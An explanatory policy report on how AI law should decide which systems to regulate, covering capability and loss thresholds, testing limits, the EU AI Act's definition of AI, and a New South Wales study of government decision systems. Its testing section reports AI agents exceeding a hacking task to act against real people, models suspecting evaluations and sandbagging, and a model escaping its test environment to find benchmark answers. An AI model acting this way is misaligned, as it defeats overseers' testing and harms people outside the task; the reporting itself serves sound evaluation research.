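GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, a measure of error in predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. An agreement among laboratories not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

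Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to indicate the least it can do, but not the most. A low loss is therefore a good reason to test a model, but a high loss doesn't justify leaving it untested. A limit on loss might also lead developers to build smaller base models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, or to spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Each laboratory measures loss on its own data, so a regulator would have to give them all the same text before it could compare their figures.

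Kaplan would combine a capability score measured after all training with tests of a model's ability to evade safety monitors and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the laboratories, where they could check models that the public can't use.

The capability score is less solid than a single number suggests. It comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the method in Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method, called item response theory, treats each test result as the product of a model's ability and a test's difficulty:

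expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Researchers can put models that took different tests on one scale by fitting the formula to many results at once. According to *Epoch AI*, a web page of notes on the index, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. A regulator could use such an index, but would need the underlying tests to check a company's score.

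### Problems with testing

A developer can estimate compute before training, but no one can test what a model can do until it exists. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early version that the developer hasn't yet fine-tuned. Studies with human volunteers take longer than benchmarks. Outside testers may not keep up with new releases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated measurements, cautions that results may appear some time after a model's release, or not at all, because METR has limited capacity.

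Testing models for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Developers were still releasing models during those weeks. The institute also believes risks now emerge earlier, during development, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

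Developers can reduce the delay by testing at intervals during training. The Forum suggests measuring how well an unfinished model predicts scientific or technical text, which gives a sign of its abilities before the usual benchmarks work. A rule can also apply to the abilities a developer expects a model to have, as Anthropic's does. The rule then applies earlier, but it relies on a forecast, which is easier to dispute than a measurement.

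A second problem is that testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. Scores depend on the prompts, the tools and the scaffolding (the software that lets a model act over many steps). Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for agents with and without careful work on these, because the difference is large enough to matter. Scores also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. No model solved AISI's hacking exercise on a budget below 30 million tokens.

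Testers with limited access to a model could miss dangerous abilities that users, with more time and newer techniques, would later find. A forum post about an Anthropic release, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that AISI seemed to have had only shallow access to the model. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. A law could require that kind of access and set the threshold somewhat below the dangerous level to allow for abilities that testers miss.

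Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Alignment evaluations examine how a model behaves, so this finding is most troubling for tests of behaviour. A model that suspects a test can still write an attack program, but it could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and testers would then underestimate its abilities.

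Capability tests are generally better at showing that a model needs oversight than at showing that it doesn't, because a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that fails to break into a test server may lack the ability, but it may also have lacked the tools or time (under-elicitation) or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Successes aren't always genuine, though. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

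Tests become less informative as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for models, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The formula behind the capability index shows why tests become less informative well before scores reach that limit. With *s* = 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and one more unit of capability raises that to 73%. A model three units above the difficulty should score 95%, and one more unit adds only about 3 points.

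METR tried to avoid this by measuring a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes skilled humans if the model completes it about half the time. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that models had nearly exhausted METR's tasks too by March 2026. She reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier chart suggested, that interval covers nearly 15 months of progress. A regulator with a 24-hour threshold couldn't have determined whether the model had crossed it.

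METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities are becoming harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this test judgement as well as coding, but people have to mark the answers, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement.

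When models score near the maximum on a test, it matters less to a regulator than to a researcher who wants to rank them. The regulator only needs to know whether a model has reached the threshold. A near-maximum score on a sound test of a dangerous skill is enough to show that, even if the test can't distinguish the model from a stronger one. Such scores are a serious problem mainly when the threshold is above the hardest task that testers have.

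### A cheap filter before an expensive test

No regulator could run a full threat simulation on every model, so the usual design has two stages. An easily applied measure determines which models need testing, and the test results determine which need safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence inside companies. A relative assessment is usually enough to clear a model well behind the frontier. If it isn't, testers look for a skill the model lacks whose absence would still hinder an attacker, and they run a simulation if they find none. In practice, developers often run some of these assessments at the same time.

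Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and 10 are dangerous. A filter selects 40 models for full testing, including 9 of the dangerous ones, and the tests identify 8 of those 9. This process requires 40 full tests instead of 200 and misses 2 dangerous models. Better tests could catch one of them, but not the one the filter did not select.

The filter should therefore accept many false alarms to avoid missing dangerous models. Heim and Koessler would use compute as the filter, but Anthropic's disclosure that some frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP shows the danger of relying on compute alone. A loss threshold would catch some efficient models that a compute threshold misses, though it would overlook gains from reinforcement learning. A few inexpensive benchmarks could detect some of those gains. A rule that sends a model for testing if it crosses *any* of these thresholds would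 miss fewer dangerous models than a rule with only one, but it would require more tests.

The two-stage design deals with the cost of testing and part of the delay. It doesn't make the second stage more accurate, so a model that hides its ability could still pass. It also works only for models that someone has measured, and measurement is harder to guarantee when anyone can download and modify a model's weights.

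### Ability and use

Even a perfect capability test would measure only what a model could do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes plans to study both whether AI systems are capable of catastrophic actions and whether they are likely to take them in practice.

Capability tests are an even weaker guide to risk when an institution acts on a model's output. A test can show that a model reads benefit claims correctly 98 times in 100, but the harm from the other two depends on the agency's procedures, including whether it stops payments before anyone reviews the claims and whether the people affected can appeal. The same model could therefore be fairly harmless at one agency and ruinous at another.

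A very simple system can also do great harm without any of the abilities these tests look for. Robodebt's averaging formula, for example, would have scored zero on tests of coding, attack planning and biology knowledge.

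## Limiting AI law to systems that learn or infer

Some researchers think AI law should not cover Robodebt because it wasn't AI. Anton van den Hengel, who directs the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, said the official report on the scheme had found "no AI involved, just ordinary human decision-making applied at scale" (Bushell-Embling, 2023, *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*). In his view, people made a bad decision and automation magnified its effect.

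Van den Hengel is right about the technique, but his claim that Robodebt would never have happened if AI had been involved is harder to accept. He himself says that AI programs do what people ask them to, and officials could have asked one to average incomes.

### Why learning systems might need their own law

People who write a rule by hand can explain each line of it, but a trained spam filter learns its rule from examples, so its developers can find out how it treats an unusual email only by testing it. Some systems also keep learning after release. They may answer the same question differently a month later, and a regulator who approved the original version would then know little about the current one.

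Many learned rules are also opaque. A bank can't tell from a large neural network's parameters why the network refused a loan. The European Central Bank (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, argues that the stricter requirements of the EU's AI Act are mainly a response to such "black-box" systems.

Some of those requirements make little sense for other software. A hand-written formula, for example, has no training data to check for quality. But the Act also requires automatic logs, human oversight and a suitable level of accuracy, and an agency could apply all of these to such a formula. For high-risk systems that involve no training, the Act applies its data requirements only to the data used for testing, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

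Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for, as well as on whether it counts as AI. Supporters of a narrow definition also worry that if every spreadsheet counted as AI, regulators would have to deal with almost every office in Europe. That would be a serious problem if the definition alone triggered the duties, but a spreadsheet of office supplies would face none under almost any definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) acknowledge that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act.

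The remaining argument is that general law, including data protection, discrimination and administrative law, already governs ordinary software. If those laws work well, a narrow AI law leaves no gap.

### The EU definition, element by element

The Commission divides the AI Act's definition of an "AI system", in Article 3(1), into seven elements. The table applies them to a simple program that refuses a benefit to anyone who earns more than €2,000 a month.

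| Element | How the Commission reads it | Does the benefit program meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software | Yes |
| "Varying levels of autonomy" | Has some independence from people; only fully manual systems fail | Probably |
| "May exhibit adaptiveness" | Can learn while in use, but doesn't have to | Not needed |
| "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Has a goal, whether or not anyone stated it | Probably |
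| "Infers" how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning, or reasons from encoded knowledge | No |
| Outputs | Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes |
| Can influence "physical or virtual environments" | Affects the world, or other software and data | Yes |

Whether a system counts as AI depends almost entirely on the word "infers". Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* (2025), a law firm's commentary, suggests that autonomy does little to separate AI from other software, since most programs run without human intervention once written.

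Under Recital 12 of the Act, "infers" covers both the process of obtaining outputs and the ability to derive "models or algorithms" from data. The Commission therefore looks at both how developers built a system and how it runs. A spam filter that applies a fixed formula to every email can still be an AI system if its developers used machine learning to find the formula.

The recital names machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as two families of techniques that allow a system to infer. The second family includes early medical expert systems, in which programmers encoded what doctors knew and software drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Yet the recital also excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons", and people defined the rules in those expert systems. Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, calls this a contradiction.

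One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the software works out how to combine the rules. A medical expert system might search hundreds of facts for a chain that explains a fever, while the benefit program only compares two numbers. But a large benefit system may also contain hundreds of rules that interact in ways nobody foresaw, and the Act has no test for when such interaction counts as reasoning.

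### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, defined AI much more broadly, covering software that produced predictions or decisions using statistical approaches, machine learning, or search and optimisation methods. The European Central Bank (2021) warned that this definition would include even a standard credit scorecard based on logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates from past cases how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome.

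The bank asked for an exemption from the high-risk duties for lenders that relied only on linear regression, logistic regression or decision trees, which sort people through a series of questions. Lenders would have qualified only if humans supervised these techniques and the techniques had a minor effect on the assessment of a person's credit. An exemption for particular techniques fits poorly with the technology-neutral approach to supervision that the bank described in the same opinion, under the principle "same activity, same risks, same supervision".

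The Council, which represents the member states' governments, narrowed the definition on 6 December 2022 to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches (Pingen, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Its version already used the word "infers" alongside the named techniques, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), published on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, welcomed the change because the original wording had risked covering many straightforward systems.

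The final Act of 2024 kept "infers" in Article 3(1) and moved the two families of techniques to recital 12. The law can therefore cover new techniques without an amendment. But statistical approaches no longer appear by name, so a regression is an AI system only if someone can show that it infers.

### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission published its guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. They don't bind the courts. They start from the recital, which excludes hand-written rules, and describe four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition.

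Basic data processing follows fixed instructions that people wrote. The Commission's examples include a database that finds all customers who bought a certain product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a dashboard that shows sales by region. Robodebt's averaging formula would almost certainly count as basic data processing.

Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for getting a good answer when the best one would take too long to find. A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead and scores each position with a formula, without having learned from past games. Such a program can be very intricate and beat nearly everyone, so the exclusion doesn't depend on complexity in the everyday sense.

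Simple prediction systems use averages or similarly basic rules. One of the Commission's examples predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The last group is "systems for improving mathematical optimization", such as a program that uses machine learning to speed up a weather simulation or allocate a satellite's bandwidth. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in this group. But they also list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that allow a system to infer, without explaining how to tell the two apart.

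The Commission's reasons for these exclusions are weaker than its examples. It suggests that a method's long use may indicate that it is only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, calls this reasoning "bizarre" in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) and argues that a method's age should be irrelevant. Long use can reveal how a method fails, but it doesn't make a wrong refusal less harmful to the person refused.

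The Commission's guidelines also exclude any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if the system uses machine learning. Read literally, they would put a neural network that predicts demand no better than last year's average outside the Act because of its poor performance. A company couldn't know whether its network was excluded until it had built and tested it, and improving the network could bring it under the Act.

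### The dispute over logistic regression

The guidelines exclude systems that improve optimisation or that speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Readers disagree about whether this excludes regression itself or only software that makes regression run faster. Banks and insurers widely use regression to assess customers, so the interpretation could decide whether many of their systems face the Act's high-risk duties.

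ICCL takes the narrower reading. It points to a later paragraph where the Commission contrasts changes that improve a system's computing performance with changes to its "decision making models". ICCL argues that a regression used to decide who is eligible for a benefit belongs in the second category, so the Act covers it. ICCL also notes that the recital describes inference as going beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning *or* modelling", so any one of the three should be enough to count as inference.

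Other readers saw a broad exemption. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression at the request of the financial sector, especially banks. Data Protection Report wrote more cautiously that regression methods "could" fall out of scope, which would take many credit and insurance systems out of the high-risk rules, and warned that courts and regulators might not follow the guidelines. *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), from Orrick, another law firm, lists the Commission's phrase about regression among non-AI systems, with no exception for decisions about people.

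ICCL's reading fits the text better. All the Commission's worked examples in that group concern faster or less demanding computation, and none involves a decision about a person. The guidelines also describe supervised learning as finding a link between inputs and known outcomes and then applying it to new cases, which is what a credit regression does. The banks' best support is the Commission's remark that "those models" don't go beyond basic data processing, because it is unclear which models the Commission means. The exclusion of systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule could also help them.

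The Commission kept the disputed wording in the version it adopted in July 2025. In March 2026 the European Central Bank asked EU lawmakers to expressly exclude linear and logistic regression from the high-risk rules for credit scoring, and suggested changing the guidelines as well. It probably would not have asked if the existing text had clearly excluded them. The bank dropped its earlier conditions about human supervision and minor effects, but accepted that a regression inside a more complex AI system might need a fuller assessment.

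The bank argued that a regression has a small, stable set of parameters whose influence anyone can check with standard tools, and that supervisors already examine banks' models closely. But in the same opinion, it explained that banking supervisors generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of the AI Act, because their job is to keep banks sound. Their scrutiny may therefore not stop a model that predicts defaults well enough to protect a lender but treats some applicants unfairly.

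The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 3(1) unchanged. It rewrote the definition of a safety component, added definitions of smaller companies and postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. In May, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) had repeated that not every automated decision system falls under the Act and referred readers back to the 2025 guidelines. In June, the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reported that financial companies still had trouble deciding which of their systems counted as AI.

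### One credit score, three techniques

Suppose a lender considers only how many years an applicant has held a job and how many payments the applicant has missed. Its credit officers could write a points table from experience:

points = 10 + (5 × years in job) − (8 × missed payments)

An applicant with four years in a job and three missed payments gets 10 + 20 − 24 = 6 points. The lender requires 10, so it refuses the loan.

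The lender could instead fit a logistic regression to the records of past borrowers. Suppose the software finds these values:

*z* = 1 + (0.5 × years in job) − (0.8 × missed payments)

probability of repayment = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

For the same applicant, *z* is 0.6 and the probability is about 65%. The lender requires 73%, which corresponds to *z* = 1, so it again refuses. Because *z* is always a tenth of the points, the regression and the table accept and refuse the same people.

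Finally, the lender could train a neural network on the same records. The network might learn that a missed payment matters less after many years in a job, a pattern neither formula can express. In this example, it also gives the applicant 65%.

| Version | Where the rule comes from | Decision | AI system under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | Credit officers' judgement | Refused | No |
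| Logistic regression | Software fits a few values to past loans | Refused | Disputed; yes on ICCL's reading |
| Neural network | Training adjusts many parameters | Refused | Yes |

One example of a high-risk use in the European Commission's 2026 draft is a numerical score, based on a person's payment behaviour and income, that supports a decision on consumer credit. All three versions do much the same job. But the high-risk duties apply only to systems that qualify as AI, so the network is the only version for which the lender would certainly have them.

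If analysts ran the regression once, multiplied its values by ten and typed them into a table, the result would be identical to the table that the credit officers wrote. The Commission counts inference during the building phase, so on ICCL's reading only the analysts' table is an AI system. A regulator couldn't tell which table was which by examining the lender's software, and would need to know how the lender chose the numbers.

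The example also shows why regression is a difficult case for the narrow view. If the law is about opacity, it should draw the line between the regression and the network, because the lender can tell a refused applicant how much each missed payment counted against them under either the officers' table or the regression. If the law is about behaviour that nobody specified, it should draw the line between the table and the regression, because the regression's values come from past data, which may reflect earlier unfair lending. An analyst can spot a suspicious value more easily in a regression than in a network, but only if someone has a reason to look.

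### Choosing a cruder tool

A law that depends on technique lets deployers, the companies and agencies that use a system, avoid its duties by changing technique. A lender, for example, can replace a neural network with a hand-written points table. Data Protection Report puts the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties at 3% of annual worldwide turnover, so the lender has a good reason to consider switching. The people it scores may then get less accurate decisions as well as less protection.

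Suppose that among 10,000 applicants who would repay, the network wrongly refuses 500 and the points table wrongly refuses 800. Switching from the network to the table then harms 300 more people. If each would have brought in €200 of profit, the lender loses €60,000, so switching pays only if it saves more than that in compliance costs. A public agency has less financial reason to avoid such errors, because it loses no customers when it wrongly refuses a benefit and may spend less.

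Linklaters expects that the uses the Act regulates heavily will often need sophisticated technology that is clearly AI. It was discussing the vague definition rather than incentives, but if it is right, this objection is weaker because deployers would have few crude tools to switch to. Its expectation is plausible for recognising faces in a crowd, but less so for credit or welfare, where a short formula can be enough. Most of the riskier systems in the New South Wales study didn't count as AI.

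The Commission's draft is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting an AI system into parts that each look harmless. Regulators should assess the parts together. This rule applies to combinations of AI systems, so it doesn't stop a company from replacing its AI with a hand-written formula.

The Act also gives companies a reason to keep old systems. A high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. DLA Piper wants clearer rules on when later changes could bring a system that was outside the Act into its scope. Until then, companies may hesitate to replace a poor formula with a better model.

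A defender of the narrow definition could answer that one aim of the law should be to encourage a switch to simpler tools. If a lender replaces an opaque neural network with a table that its staff can read, applicants can find out why they were refused and challenge mistakes. This is a good answer when the danger comes from opacity, but not when the rule is easy to read and wrong, as Robodebt's averaging formula was.

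## Regulating by the effect of a decision, whatever the technique

An effect-based trigger depends on what a decision does to people, so an agency that stops someone's benefit would have the same duties whether it used a neural network, a regression or a hand-written formula. The argument for this is that an estimate of someone's income does no harm until the agency treats it as proof of a debt and demands payment. The person then loses the same amount of money however the agency calculated the estimate.

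### The argument from decisions

While EU governments were narrowing the AI Act's definition of AI, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, and the digital rights group Access Now argued in AlgorithmWatch's *EU policy makers* that what counts is the impact on people, "not the specific type of technology causing the impact". They pointed out that public authorities already ran welfare payments and unemployment training with software that used no complex machine learning.

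Their argument also rested on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already leaves out harmless software. Adding a narrow definition of AI therefore mainly exempts systems whose use lawmakers had judged risky. In early 2025 the groups and other organisations repeated the demand in AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*, which asked the Commission to state explicitly that the definition covers comparatively simple systems, but the Commission did not do so.

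FlowingData's *Definition of an algorithm* (2021) reproduces a passage from a 2021 MIT Technology Review article on the meaning of "algorithm" by Kristian Lum, a statistician, and Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist. In it, Lum explains that an algorithm's impact depends on the data it works on and the context in which someone uses the result. The same algorithm can do good in one setting and have a very different effect in another. For instance, a clinic could use a formula that predicts missed appointments to decide who gets a reminder or who loses a place on the waiting list, and an inspector couldn't tell which from the formula alone.

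Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, objected in a 2022 essay for WIRED to limiting the definition of AI to "complex" machine learning, because some systems might then escape oversight. According to Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she preferred a simple, broad definition, which she thought would encourage clear and maintainable AI. Bryson (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, calls the Act that was eventually adopted "a rock-solid piece of legislation".

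Bryson and AlgorithmWatch wanted to broaden the term "AI" to cover simple systems. Bello y Villarino and colleagues would instead assess the risk of every automated decision system, at least in government, whether or not it uses AI, as Canada's federal directive already does. Their approach is easier to defend because it can cover a calculation as simple as dividing a year's income by 26 without calling it artificial intelligence.

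An effect-based trigger can also work early, because an agency knows which decision it wants to automate before anyone writes the software. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't list the decisions that customers will later make with it, so this trigger is a poor way to choose which frontier models to examine during training.

### Six signs of elevated risk

None of these arguments shows how many risky systems a rule limited to AI would miss in practice. The New South Wales study was an attempt to count them.

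Its data began with a survey in *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (2024), for which Weatherall, Henman and colleagues asked 206 state departments and agencies which automated systems they used in decisions affecting the public, and 77 replied. The state Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, then invited agencies to correct and add to the list. Bello y Villarino and colleagues combined the results, removed local councils' systems and those that agencies had only planned or had already abandoned, and were left with 163.

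They took their measure of risk from the NSW Government's *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024), which lists six questions for officials to ask. The examples below come from the same document.

| Indicator | What the official must ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on decisions | Does the system make or directly influence a government decision with legal or similarly significant effect? | Deciding whether to issue a fine |
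| Real-world action | Does it trigger an action with more than a negligible effect? | An automated alert |
| Autonomy | Does it run, or could it do harm, without a person starting it? | A self-driving vehicle |
| Sensitive data | Did its training use sensitive information, or can its output contain any? | Face matching |
| Unintended harm | Could failure, misuse or unsuitable deployment hurt a person or group? | A system that relies on data nobody can verify |
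| Explainability | Does it fail to explain its output to lay people and experts? | Information that shapes policy |

A single "yes" is enough for the risk to count as elevated, and an official who is unsure must assume that it is. The first two questions are about effects, but those on autonomy, training data and explanations concern features that are more common in AI. If the list is biased, it is towards rating learning systems as risky, because they have more ways to get a "yes".

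One researcher rated every system against these indicators, the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the EU definition of AI. The researcher did this over several weeks without looking back at earlier ratings. Systems were left out of the comparison if their descriptions had too little detail for a clear answer.

The two measures of risk agreed on 76 (73%) of the 104 systems with clear ratings on both, compared with about 53% expected by chance. The EU lists uses while New South Wales asks about characteristics, so this agreement is some reassurance that the results don't depend on the wording of the state's questions, although the same person applied both measures.

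### AI status as a test for risk

The study gives counts for the 113 systems with clear ratings on both risk and AI status. Adding totals and rates to these counts tests the proxy more fully.

| | Elevated risk | No elevated risk | Total | Share with elevated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as AI | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% |
| Does not count as AI | 29 | 34 | 63 | 46% |
| All systems | 49 | 64 | 113 | 43% |
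| **Share that counts as AI** | 41% | 47% | 44% | |

A useful proxy would flag a larger share of the risky systems than of the others, and AI status doesn't. Picking 50 of the 113 systems at random would catch about 22 of the 49 risky ones on average (50 × 49 ÷ 113), slightly more than picking the 50 that count as AI.

The gap between 40% and 46% doesn't show that AI systems are safer, because chance could easily produce it in a group this small. If the 113 were a random sample of similar systems, the 95% confidence interval would run from AI systems being 24 percentage points less likely to carry elevated risk to 12 points more likely. There could be a moderate link in either direction, but probably not a strong one.

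Corrective Services NSW, for example, uses a partly automated decision tree, called OIMS, to help classify prisoners. Weatherall and colleagues note that a mistake can endanger the community or harm a vulnerable prisoner. The NSW Ombudsman's *Compendium of ADM systems* (2024) also lists a plan to automate the process further with predictive analytics. A rule limited to AI might apply once the analytics are added, but the existing tree already affects how the state treats prisoners.

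Other rule-based systems in the study manage defendants in the state's Drug Court, handle crime victims' cases, process food businesses' licences in bulk and calculate food inspection results from checklists. Even simple rules can fail. State law prohibits obscene or offensive names, but a journalist discovered that the automated online birth registration system did not reliably enforce the ban.

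By contrast, the board that runs Lord Howe Island has a program trained to recognise rodents in field camera pictures. Unlike a decision tree written by officials, it learns from data, but its errors don't deprive anyone of liberty or income.

None of this shows that the prison or court systems are badly run. Bello y Villarino and colleagues say agencies may have built them all with great care, and in most of the systems a person makes the final decision. They are concerned that the state's framework didn't require anyone to check. The little evidence on what agencies do without such a requirement is mixed. Weatherall and colleagues obtained 26 detailed follow-up responses, which showed that accuracy testing was common but fewer than half of the systems had any legal input during design.

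### How far to trust the ratings

The researcher worked mostly from the agencies' own descriptions, which the Ombudsman published without verifying. The one-sentence entry for OIMS leaves out how often staff overrule the decision tree and what follows from a classification, both of which matter a good deal to how risky the system is.

The second researcher agreed with the first on only 18 of 34 randomly chosen systems. That is a weak result, but less weak than it sounds, because in 11 of the 16 disagreements one researcher said only that they couldn't tell, while the other either gave a clear answer from background knowledge or saw no elevated risk. Only four were direct contradictions. One was about a scheme that automatically refunds motorway tolls, and the other three were about chatbots.

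The chatbots are a bigger problem for the study than one would expect from only three systems. They planned tourists' itineraries, answered questions about leave and replied to queries about a website. The first researcher thought such narrow tools posed no elevated risk, while the second thought their autonomy was enough to raise it. If all three count as AI and the second researcher was right, using AI status as the test would catch 23 of the 52 risky systems and wrongly flag 27 of the 61 others. Both shares are 44%, so the conclusion still holds.

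But the second researcher saw only about a fifth of the systems. If disputed chatbots were as common in the rest, there would be about 14 of them. Moving them all would mean that 54% of the risky systems and 32% of the others were AI, which would make AI status a modestly useful warning sign. This is close to the worst case for the study, since it assumes that all 14 were AI and had a clear rating to begin with. The team released its ratings as a dataset, *Analysis of Risk levels and use of AI in Automated Decision-Making systems* (2025), so anyone can test a different view of chatbots.

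The study also leaves out some areas where AI might be most dangerous. It has no police systems, because the police are outside the Ombudsman's mandate, and no clinical decisions in health care, because the original survey excluded them. It doesn't cover private companies either. Face recognition and diagnostic software could well have added to the number of systems that were both AI and high-risk.

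Above all, the ratings describe potential risk, and nobody followed the systems to see whom they hurt. Bello y Villarino and colleagues mention a simple system in the state that caused real harm by automatically taking money people owed the government from their bank accounts, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often simple systems cause harm.

### The base-rate objection

A defender of AI-only rules can say much the same about every famous scandal that involved a simple system. Governments run many simple systems, so these will turn up in a lot of scandals even if each one is fairly safe. A comparison should use the base rate, meaning how often systems of each kind go wrong.

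Suppose a government has 1,000 rule-based systems and 20 that use machine learning, and that 10 of the rule-based systems and 2 of the machine-learning systems do serious harm. Five out of every six scandals would then involve a rule-based system. But only 1% of the rule-based systems would have done serious harm, compared with 10% of the machine-learning systems, so each machine-learning system would be ten times as risky.

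Those numbers are invented, but simple tools are common. In the survey by Weatherall and colleagues, the most common technology was structured decision-making, in which software leads an official through set steps. It was used in 45 of the 99 state systems that agencies classified.

A list of scandals can also mislead by making complex systems look safer than they are. Investigators can read a hand-written formula and show that it is wrong, but an unfair neural network may go unnoticed for years. Public registers of government algorithms can create the opposite bias. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) relays a warning from Soizic Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana, a Spanish civil society network, that a register using the EU's definition of AI could leave out rule-based scoring and eligibility systems altogether, making them harder for journalists and researchers to find.

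The New South Wales study answers part of the objection because it counted all the systems it could find instead of starting from known failures. Simple systems made up most of the elevated-risk group, and a simple system was about as likely as an AI system to have an elevated rating.

It does not answer the rest of the objection. A yes-or-no rating doesn't measure how bad the harm would be or how many people it would reach. If a typical risky AI system did five times as much damage as a typical risky simple one, the 20 AI systems would account for far more expected harm than the 29 simple ones, but the table would be the same. The survey also covered only systems that help the government make decisions about people, so all of them had passed a rough test of effect before anyone rated them. Knowing whether a system was AI added little to that test, but it might add more in a set that included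 all kinds of software.

The study also does not test the effect-based trigger. The researcher judged risk largely by effects, so a trigger built from the same six questions would catch all 49 risky systems by definition. A fair comparison of the two triggers would need an independent measure of harm, such as how many decisions each system's agency had to reverse on appeal over several years.

Even if the base-rate objection is right about the risk of each system, it doesn't follow that a law should exempt simple ones. In the invented example, a rule limited to machine learning would miss 10 of the 12 harmful systems. The objection does show that checking simple systems could be less productive, which is a reason to make the first check quick. In the example, a reviewer would have to look at 100 rule-based systems on average to find a harmful one, compared with 10 learning systems.

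### Covering more systems without drowning in them

A quick check may be realistic. *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that New South Wales replaced its framework in January 2026. An official from the state's Office for AI says in Digital NSW's *AI for public servants* that the old assessment could take more than 40 hours. The new one starts with 16 questions, takes about 15 minutes and calculates the level of risk, so officials no longer choose the rating. At that speed, agencies could screen all 163 systems in about 41 hours, roughly as long as one assessment could take under the old framework.

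The new questions cover matters such as autonomy, the data involved and the type of decision. Most of them would also make sense for a hand-written rule, but the framework still applies only to AI. Western Australia, by contrast, makes agencies assess rules-based automation too, according to iTnews' *WA agencies made to check AI and automated decision tools' risks*.

Grady (2023), in *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral*, also objects that a broad definition of AI penalises technologies that pose no new risks, and would regulate only the approaches that create significant challenges. Some features of AI do seem to justify extra duties, and Bello y Villarino and colleagues accept that autonomy, adaptability and inscrutability may deserve special attention. But they point out that most of what the frameworks require, such as testing, monitoring and data quality checks, would improve simple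 systems too. People who bear a risk also care less about whether it is new than about whether anyone is dealing with it, and an old risk should be exempt only if existing law controls it adequately.

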